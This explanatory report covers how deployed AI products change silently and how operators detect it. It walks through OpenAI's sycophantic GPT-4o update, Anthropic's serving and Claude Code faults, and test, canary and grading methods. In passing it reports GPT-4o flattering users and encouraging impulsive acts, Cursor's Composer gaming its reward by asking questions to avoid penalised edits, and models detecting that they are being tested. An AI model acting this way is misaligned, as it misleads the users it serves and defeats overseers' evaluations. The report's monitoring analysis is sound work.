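Suppose a provider runs a ready-made shopping assistant for the shoe shop and other shops, and deletes one line from the assistant's system prompt: "Check the returns page before you answer questions about returns."

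| Trigger | When it applies | Duty | Does the deleted line set it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark results or refusals shift past a threshold, or a dangerous new ability appears | Full re-evaluation | Almost certainly not |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a threshold | Updated documentation | Only if enough of the prompts concern returns |
| Component | The provider modifies a part such as the system prompt, a filter, routing or a tool | A logged disclosure within a set time | Yes |

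General maths and coding benchmarks would not detect the edit, and neither would most drift tests. If 10 of 10,000 test prompts concern returns, the edit could spoil all ten answers and change only 0.1% of the total. But the shop's customers would be badly affected, since many of them ask about returns.

Only the component trigger reliably covers this edit, but it would also cover a spelling correction. A provider that adjusts its prompts daily would produce a long log in which few entries matter. The log would still help the engineer at the shoe shop, who could see that the prompt had changed between the customer's question and his own test.

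The length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance, since a different single line, such as "Never refuse a request", could set off all three triggers. Fixed tests can also miss changes because, as Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge, a provider that knows the test prompts can keep those answers steady while others drift. The triggers are aimed at companies that control a hosted service, so the shop would need its own log if it had written its own system prompt and deleted the line itself.

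### What pinning a snapshot secures

Pinning a model means requesting a dated snapshot by name instead of an alias. The operator should then keep getting the same weights when the provider points the alias to another snapshot, so an engineer can still test the weights that produced a customer's answer.

The rest of a provider's system can change even when the model does not. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) studied the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI returned with responses to identify the configuration that produced them. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints for six model names, always using the same prompt, a fixed seed and a temperature of 0. Four of the names were dated snapshots, and each of these returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints. No fingerprint accounted for more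 than 18.8% of the responses under any of the six names.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even a pinned name does not point to one stable configuration. That seems right, but a new fingerprint does not prove that the weights or the answers changed. OpenAI has never publicly explained exactly what the fingerprint covers and has since deprecated the field. The log-probability study tracked one of the same snapshots, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", from June to December 2025 and detected no change. The two studies covered different periods, but their results are compatible if OpenAI spreads requests over many slightly different servers that behave almost alike.

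Pinning a model version also doesn't guarantee the same behavior at another company. Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 snapshot can refuse a request on one service and answer it on the other. Hosts may also compress a model's weights to save money. Of the seven hosts in the scorecard, only Together AI states the numerical precision of each model.

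Every pinned model version is eventually retired, and the date depends on the host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. An operator who isn't ready for a retirement can sometimes keep using the model for a while by moving to another host, though the filters and serving software there may differ.

Companies either reject requests for a retired model or redirect them to a newer one. OpenAI's standard API rejects them, which breaks the product but makes the cause clear to the operator. Together AI redirected the old Mistral name to a newer model, and Groq, another host, does the same with old names for Llama models. The product keeps working, but on a model the operator may never have tested. In both cases, engineers can no longer investigate old failures on the original weights unless the model is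 open-weight and somebody kept a copy.

### Products retrained within hours

Pinning can't help when the product depends on constant retraining. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published two accounts of language models it retrains on data from live use.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and making no suggestion scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

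This type of training requires data from the current version of the model, so each update has to reach users before the next can begin. In September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

By March 2026, Cursor was applying a similar process to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant regression.

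Some faults came from training. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so the model was never penalised for a broken call on a difficult task. Training then made such calls more common, and Cursor corrected this by counting them as failures. Later, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the scoring did not penalise it for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues say the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not caught the problem through monitoring and changed the rewards.

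At one release every five hours, the model that made an edit on Monday may be up to 19 versions out of date by the time a programmer complains about the edit on Friday. Cursor's engineers have to know which version handled the request before they can rerun it.

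## What have published investigations of model failures found?

Outside monitoring can show that a model changed, but finding out why usually requires the company's own records. Three investigations that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 and 2026 describe in detail which changes caused failures and how the companies fixed them.

The published investigations can't show how common model failures are. Companies chose what to publish and did so after loud public complaints, so the investigations leave out failures that nobody noticed or that a company fixed quietly. The number of complaints isn't a reliable measure either. According to the software developer Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

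### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

In late April 2025, GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that it "has potential". More seriously, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

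The cause was a new round of training. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them in a single model. Training included reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

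An invented example shows how changes that are harmless alone can add up to a problem. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' votes, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If votes make up 10% of the total reward, the frank answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. Raising the votes' share by 15 percentage points, to 25%, leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.725 to 0.675, so an engineer who tested either of two such changes alone would see no problem. Together, the two changes raise the share to 40%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

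The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks, including tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that users preferred this version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. An A/B test resembles a canary release, but this one could not expose the fault because flattery improved the metrics OpenAI was tracking. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

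The warning came from staff who tried the model by hand. OpenAI says some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. In both accounts, managers gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' unease.

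OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users complained almost immediately, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Hints of a wider problem had appeared in March, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

On Monday, the teams that work on ChatGPT met to find out which part of the update was to blame. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, likewise blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI was more cautious and named several changes that may have combined to cause the problem. Neither account describes a test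 that removes the changes one at a time, so it remains uncertain how much users' votes contributed.

OpenAI had begun correcting the model before the teams met. Late on Sunday, it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. But the version it restored, a March update called GG, was also sycophantic. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

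GG therefore became the default again for hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI did not replace it with the less validating GPT-5 until August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The reporters do not sort these cases by model version, so the figures can't show how much harm HH did in its few days or how much of it an older version would have avoided.

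OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned to offer optional early trials of some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

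### Anthropic's three serving faults, August to September 2025

In the summer of 2025, some customers received worse answers from Anthropic's Claude models even though the models' weights had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three separate faults in the software and servers that ran the models.

**Misrouted requests.** On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers sent more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

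About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Even a low error rate can affect many users if they send enough messages. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice, the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one message was misrouted, the next ones probably were too. Some users therefore got a string of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

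On 25 August, a faulty configuration reached servers that used TPUs, AI chips designed by Google, and corrupted some of their output. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the text, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

Anthropic deployed new code for choosing tokens on 25 or 26 August (it gives both dates). This code exposed a bug in the compiler, which turns engineers' code into instructions for the TPUs. The bug could remove the most probable token from the candidates. In the boots example, losing "30" would leave "14" as the only realistic answer.

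Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and it normally released changes to a small canary group first. The benchmarks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

Averages can also conceal a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a correctly configured server passes 90% of test questions and a wrongly configured one passes 70%. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server, the overall pass rate falls by only 0.16 percentage points. As a rough rule, a fall stands out from chance when it is at least twice its standard error, the typical size of a random difference. The number of questions needed before and after the change is then about:

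questions = [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (fall ÷ 2)²

Here a and b are the pass rates before and after, written as fractions. The formula gives about 280,000 questions at 0.8% misrouting and about 800 at 16%. If engineers test only the wrongly configured servers, they need about 30 questions.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual criticism. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load change, which had seemed routine.

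The three faults were hard to diagnose partly because they overlapped. Each produced different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates, so the reports looked like random decline with no single cause. The same model also behaved differently depending on the platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

Privacy controls were another obstacle. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. These limits protect customers, but they also meant that engineers often could not see failed requests and so could not try to repeat them.

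The compiler fault was the hardest to pin down, for reasons that go back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of 0. The models calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32-bit for speed. Two steps that should have picked the same token as most probable could then pick different ones, which sometimes caused the token to be dropped. Engineers added a workaround for this case.

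In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in "approximate top-k", a shortcut that finds the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but with certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

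Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before or after the shortcut, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic does not explain this in detail, but compilers commonly optimise neighbouring operations together. If that happened here, adding a debugging step could have changed the instructions for the operation being examined, and the failure might not have occurred in the altered program. Even 500 clean runs with the debugging tools on would then be weak evidence about what customers were getting with the tools off.

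Anthropic's engineers reduced the problem to a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors, and sent it to the team that maintains the compiler. They had already rolled back the new code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and they did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported similar problems. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there too as a precaution. They also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

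The other two faults were simpler to correct. On 2 September, Anthropic rolled back the configuration that had caused the corrupted output. On 4 September, it began deploying a fix for the routing fault, which reached all of Anthropic's own platform by 16 September and Bedrock by 18 September.

The public notices changed as engineers learned more. A 29 August notice, preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), described lower quality on two Opus models and attributed this to an update to the serving software. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported two resolved faults that affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. The 17 September postmortem described all three faults. Either early notice alone would have given customers an incomplete explanation.

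Anthropic said it would develop tests that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, and run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It added a check, run before each release, for unexpected characters. It also planned tools for investigating user reports without weakening users' privacy.

### Anthropic's three Claude Code changes, March to April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explained another run of complaints, this time about Claude Code. It again identified three overlapping causes, all in the harness, including its system prompt. The model's weights had not changed. The problems affected operators who built products with the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for making agents, but not customers who called the API directly.

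On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Longer reasoning usually gives better results, but at the high setting Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code stored its earlier reasoning, and a bug in that change made the program forgetful. On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer.

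The bug of 26 March affected the model's reasoning, which Claude Code keeps in the conversation so that the reasons for each edit remain available later. Anthropic also caches recent conversations so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. The cache expires after an hour without activity, and the model then has to process the entire conversation again. To reduce this processing, Anthropic meant to remove old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead, the program removed all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session.

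Suppose a programmer returns from lunch and asks Claude Code to tidy up the shoe shop's checkout. Claude Code works out that it must leave one odd-looking function alone because the warehouse system depends on it. That reasoning was supposed to stay in the conversation, but the bug removed it a turn or two later, and the model might then delete the function. The repeated removals also changed the text that Anthropic had cached, so the servers had to reprocess more of it. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

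All three changes had passed internal checks. Tests of the medium setting showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks, which Anthropic considered a good trade. The caching change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and trials by staff. Several weeks of internal testing found no regression from the length limits.

Complaints began soon after the first change. Fortune (2026) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not distinguish the reports from normal variation, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problem. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, defended the medium setting as a "sweet spot" for most users. He asked one user who had complained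 to send examples so his team could check whether the behaviour was "within variance".

Users tried to measure the decline themselves. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik analysed 6,852 session files with Claude's help and blamed the decline on a February update that hid the model's reasoning from the screen. Cherny replied that the update changed only the display. He argued that anyone who studied users' saved files might conclude that the model had stopped reasoning, because the update also kept the raw reasoning out of those files.

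Benchmark scores that seemed to show a decline in Claude's performance were also hard to interpret. Paul Calcraft, a researcher, pointed out that the scores came from different sets of tests and differed little where the sets overlapped, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*.

benvanik was right that something had gone wrong, though probably not about the main cause. One part of the analysis remains unexplained. It dates the start of the decline to February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's account. Cherny mentioned another change from that month, which let Opus 4.6 decide for itself how long to reason, but Anthropic's investigation does not include it among the causes. Either the saved files gave a misleading picture of February, or the published explanation is incomplete.

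Two experiments made the caching bug difficult to reproduce. One tested how the servers queued messages and ran only for Anthropic's staff, so they were not using quite the same system as customers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers had. Neither experiment concerned caching, so engineers had little reason to switch them off before trying to reproduce the bug. The bug also appeared only after an hour's pause, which a short test would not include. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

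Anthropic called these long-idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) estimated in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he spends more time prompting in them than in new sessions. He had 11 open when he wrote, after closing dozens more earlier that week.

Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April and fixed the caching bug on 10 April. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of tests than before. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the length limits in place, and Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) relays one Reddit user's claim that the limits remained after that date, but there appears to be no evidence for this beyond the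 user's statement.

Anthropic promised to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. It said it would run a broad set of tests on every model before each change to the system prompt, and more gradually release changes that might make the model less capable. It also opened an account on X to explain its product decisions. One commenter quoted by InfoQ wanted users to be notified whenever the system prompt changes.

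### How long the faults lasted

The table counts from the first day of each fault to the day the company corrected it.

| Fault | Start | Correction | Days elapsed | Layer | How the company found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | About 29 April, when the rollback finished | 5 | Weights | Users' complaints and internal monitoring |
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September; 18 September on Bedrock | 30; 44 on Bedrock | Routing | Investigation after users' complaints |
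| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Serving software | Investigation after users' complaints |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 | 9 or 10; 17 or 18 | Serving software | Engineers noticed it on Haiku 3.5; users' reports pointed to Opus 3 |
| Lower reasoning default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Harness | Users' complaints |
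| Caching bug | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Harness | Investigation after users' complaints |
| Length limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | System prompt | Broader tests during the investigation |

Some dates are inexact. The postmortem gives 4 September as the end of the fault on Haiku 3.5, but Anthropic elsewhere gave 5 September. The corrupted output ended on the Opus models by 28 August but continued on Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

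Only the GPT-4o dates clearly separate time to detect from time to fix. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem and two more to finish removing it, though its change to the system prompt reduced the harm within hours of the decision to act. Detecting the problem with the length limits took nearly all of the four days, because Anthropic withdrew the instruction as soon as a test showed the drop.

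Neither measure suits the lower reasoning default. Anthropic knew what it had changed and when, and had told users in a message inside the program. Users began to object soon afterwards. For most of the 34 days, Anthropic tried to make the setting easier to find and change, before accepting that users wanted the old default back.

### Which faults could tests have caught?

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before launch. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study that found that models trained to predict human preferences often favour a convincing sycophantic answer over a more accurate one. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, and VentureBeat reported soon after the rollback that an outside developer, Tim Duffy, had already made one. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, agrees that the company should have had such a test, but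 in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) he also asks what it would have shown. A poor score might have stopped the launch, or managers might have set it aside in favour of the A/B results, as they did with the testers' unease.

Better tests could also have caught the length limits, since Anthropic's broader set of tests caught them a few days after release. A simple scan for Thai or Chinese characters in English answers would probably have exposed the corrupted output if it had covered enough answers from the TPU servers.

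A test could have found the caching bug by leaving a session idle for more than an hour, continuing it for several turns and checking which reasoning remained. Anthropic later ran its review tool on the faulty code. The tool found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had enough of the surrounding code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after shipping the bug, and it has not reported how often the tool flags correct code.

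The misrouting and the compiler fault were much harder to find before release. The misrouting became serious only when a later, routine change altered the flow of live traffic. The compiler fault depended on batch sizes and neighbouring operations, so a test would have had to match the live servers closely. Continuous tests on those servers are more likely to find such faults, but only after they have affected some customers.

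Anthropic correctly predicted from its tests that the reasoning default would bring slightly worse work and shorter waits. It misjudged how much its customers would mind the worse work, and learned this from their complaints. More testing would therefore not have settled the dispute over the default.

User reports contributed to all of these investigations. Relying on such reports works best when a person reads the model's output. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that someone working with Claude Code directly can notice a decline and correct it, but that in an automated process the damage may not show until three tasks later.

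## How can operators detect failures that raise no error?

In an automated process, often nobody reads the model's output, so the operator needs another way to notice when it gets worse. Ordinary monitoring software checks whether a service responds, how long it takes and how many requests end in an error. A chatbot that wrongly tells a customer she has 14 days to return her boots passes all three checks, because the server delivered a well-formed answer on time.

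Automatic monitoring works well for faults that stop or slow a service. Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues found that it had detected 74% of 156 severe incidents on a large platform that serves language models. Wrong content is harder to detect. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures in a personal-assistant system that Wu runs. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days while thousands of automated tests kept passing. A person found about 70% of them by reading the output as a user would.

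In one case, a logging bug saved an error page in place of the model's news input. The model turned the error page into a confident report on a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent out the report as a routine digest. An ordinary program would probably have crashed or displayed the error.

Wu's figures come from one system and cover only failures that the automated checks had missed at first, so they can't be used to estimate the share of all failures that such checks miss. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classes 19 of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that no alert fired. The incidents come largely from sources such as court records, regulators and the press, and include the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software, so this share is weak evidence about ordinary AI products.

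Bajaj also says developers noticed an unannounced change to GPT-4 in March 2023 about 168 hours after it began. The paper gives no source next to this figure, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only that month, so it is best to disregard the number.

### Six methods of detection

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set before an update | Large declines on familiar questions | Questions nobody thought to include | Any operator that can delay the update |
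| Canary release | Faults that appear only with real requests | Small declines, and harm that shows after the trial | Whoever chooses which version gets a request |
| Repeated tests on the live service | Unannounced changes to the model or the software around it | Faults on routes the tests don't take | Anyone who can send requests, if the contract allows it |
| Graded samples of real traffic | Wrong answers to questions that customers really ask | Rare failures, and errors the grader can't recognise | Operators that may read users' requests |
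| User reports | New kinds of failure | Wrong answers that users believe | Operators whose users see the output |
| Alarms on agents' actions | Forbidden or missing actions, whatever the text says | Permitted actions taken for a bad reason | Whoever runs the harness or the tools |

There is no standard way to combine them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers for NIST and held three workshops with practitioners. They found no agreement on what to measure, how often to measure it, or how large a change should prompt action.

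### Test sets and acceptance gates

A fixed test set is a list of requests, each paired with a known correct answer or with properties that any correct answer must have. The operator runs it before adopting a new snapshot, prompt or other change. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run before every change. The shoe shop's set might include twenty wordings of the returns question and every question the chatbot has previously got wrong.

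Even an edit that looks harmless needs testing. Commey gave two small open-weight models 30 questions to answer from supplied documents, with citations. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, passed 26, but only 9 after Commey added general-purpose rules to the user's prompt. Stricter instructions about output format improved both models' scores on a different task, extracting data from text. Larger models may react less strongly, but an operator can't tell without running the tests.

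A set of 100 questions can't detect small declines. If the share of wrong answers rises from 2.0% to 2.8%, the set will produce about three wrong answers on average instead of two.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% of teams worked without formal benchmarks and relied on A/B tests or expert feedback. The study draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people working on 86 agents in production or pilot use. One team kept an old model running beside newer ones because an upgrade could break its agent. The data date from April to November 2025, and the sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks.

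*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes using test results to decide whether to adopt an update. The operator writes a contract, which is a list of requirements with a threshold for each. It then groups its tests by the risk they address and scores each group separately, so that gains in one group can't hide a decline in another. An acceptance gate compares the scores with the contract and holds the update for review if any score falls short. In the paper's example, an assistant that writes database code must pass more than 95% of its functional tests, follow the required format every time and produce no security violations.

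Chishti and colleagues have not tried the gates in a live product. They did a small manual check of seven Claude models through the web interface, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Results for database and login code were stable between models, but results for structured data varied more, which an overall score could have hidden. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python.

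Chishti and colleagues saw a database function from Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail a test the next, and they take this as a sign of a silent change. Random sampling could explain the result just as well, since they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

They call their thresholds intuitive and do not say how many runs a gate needs. The number of runs matters most when the threshold is 0% or 100%. Five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 45%. But with 500 runs, a model that follows the format 99.9% of the time has a 39% chance of failing a gate that requires 100%.

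A gate also works only for changes the operator can refuse. The shop can stay on a pinned snapshot until the new one passes, but it can't block a change to its provider's router or filters.

### Shadow deployments and canary releases

Some faults appear only with real requests. In a shadow deployment, the new version answers live requests alongside the old one, but customers see only the old version's answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests shadow deployment for high-risk uses because it exposes no patient to the new model's mistakes. However, customers can't react to answers they never see, and a shadow agent can't issue a real refund, so the operator doesn't learn what would have happened after the new version's answer or action.

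A canary release exposes some customers to the new version, and *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends comparing that version's quality, delay and cost with the old one's. Software can measure delay and cost automatically, but somebody has to decide what counts as quality. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o went wrong because the flattering version did better on the quality measures the company had chosen.

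Customers' questions can also change during a trial. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that researchers have given this problem little formal study, and that the new version may have learned from distorted data. If the shop randomly assigns requests to the two versions over the same days, both receive the same mix of questions, so a sale on boots favours neither. A sale could still bias the results if the shop compares the new version's performance this week with the old version's last week. Even a fair trial in January gives little evidence of how well either version will handle the questions customers ask before Christmas.

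### Repeated tests on the live service

After release, the operator can keep sending its test set to the live service, perhaps every hour. A shop that rents its model has few other ways to notice a change that the provider hasn't announced. Tracking log-probabilities is cheaper where the API allows it, but it shows only that the model changed, while the test set shows whether answers about returns got worse.

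The tests have to take the same routes as customers' requests. If all the tests come from one account, sticky routing may send them all to a healthy server while some customers reach a faulty one. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected when they were being tested, so test questions should look like ordinary ones.

### How many graded answers are enough?

The operator can find wrong answers to real questions by having people or another model grade the answers to a random sample of live requests. Graders need something to compare the answers with, but Rao and colleagues report that correct answers often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist. Answers about returns are easy to grade because the shop can give the grader its returns page.

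Suppose 2.0% of the old version's answers are wrong, and the shop wants to know whether a new version has raised this to 2.8%. The number of answers to grade from each version is about:

answers per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (b − a)²

Here a and b are the two failure rates, written as fractions. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%: if the versions are equally good, chance alone produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors, in either direction, 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the shop will detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. With these failure rates:

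7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0272) ÷ 0.008² = 7.84 × 0.0468 ÷ 0.000064 ≈ 5,700

The shop therefore has to grade about 5,700 answers from each version.

How long this takes depends on traffic and the new version's share of it. The table is based on the assumption that the shop grades every answer from the new version and an equal number from the old one.

| Requests a day | New version gets 5% | New version gets half |
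|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 114 days | 11 to 12 days |
| 100,000 | Just over 1 day | Under 3 hours |

At 1,000 requests a day, a two-day canary that sends 5% of traffic to the new version produces only 100 answers from it, enough to detect only a severe fault. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 10% would take about 135 answers from each version, or roughly three days.

Grading also costs money. Commey estimates that grading a thousand answers costs $1,000 or more with human graders and $10 to $50 with AI graders. At those rates, grading 11,400 answers would cost at least $11,400 with people and between $114 and $570 with a model.

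Tracking more measures raises the chance of a false alarm. If the shop compares the two versions on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The shop can cut the rate for each measure to 0.25%, but then it needs about 10,900 graded answers from each version. Checking one measure every day and stopping at the first alarm also raises the false-alarm rate. A small shop would do better to choose two or three measures in advance and check any other surprising result on fresh data.

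### Splitting results by version, route and user group

An average can hide a severe fault that affects only a small share of traffic, as with Anthropic's misrouted requests. The operator therefore has to label each graded answer with its version, route and user group, and compare matching groups of answers.

An average can also rise when nothing is wrong with the new version. Say the chatbot gets 1% of English questions and 6% of German ones wrong. If the shop opens a branch in Austria and the share of German questions grows from 20% to 36%, the overall failure rate rises from 2.0% to 2.8%, although the chatbot is no worse in either language.

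A random sample of 5,700 answers contains only about 57 from a route that carries 1% of traffic. The operator can sample small groups more heavily and correct for this when it calculates the overall rate. But each extra group adds another comparison, which is another chance of a false alarm.

### Errors of AI graders

AI graders make it practical to check large samples, but they also make mistakes. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) built an automated observer to take over some of the reading that had exposed the earlier failures. Fixed rules scan each day's output for signs such as error codes, and a model grades whatever the rules flag. To save space, the software showed the grader only the beginning and end of long texts, and the grader mistakenly reported one of them as cut off. Wu now discards any reported failure that the grader can't support with an exact quotation.

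In tests on past output, the rules caught all six known failures and raised no false alarms on four clean texts, but they missed all four new kinds of failure. Catching the six known failures shows that the rules work as intended, but Wu had written them with past failures in mind. The AI grader normally receives only what the rules flag, so the new kinds of failure would not have reached it.

Wu also cites research in which AI graders favoured text they had written. A grader from another developer may reduce this bias, but it can still accept a plausible "14 days" if it doesn't have the returns policy.

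Even a fairly accurate grader distorts the failure rate. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 2% of correct ones. When 2.0% of answers are really wrong, the grader reports:

0.90 × 2.0% + 0.02 × 98.0% = 3.8%

More than half of these reported failures are correct answers. When the true failure rate is 2.8%, the grader marks 4.5% of answers as failures. The extra noise raises the number of answers needed per version from about 5,700 to about 12,500.

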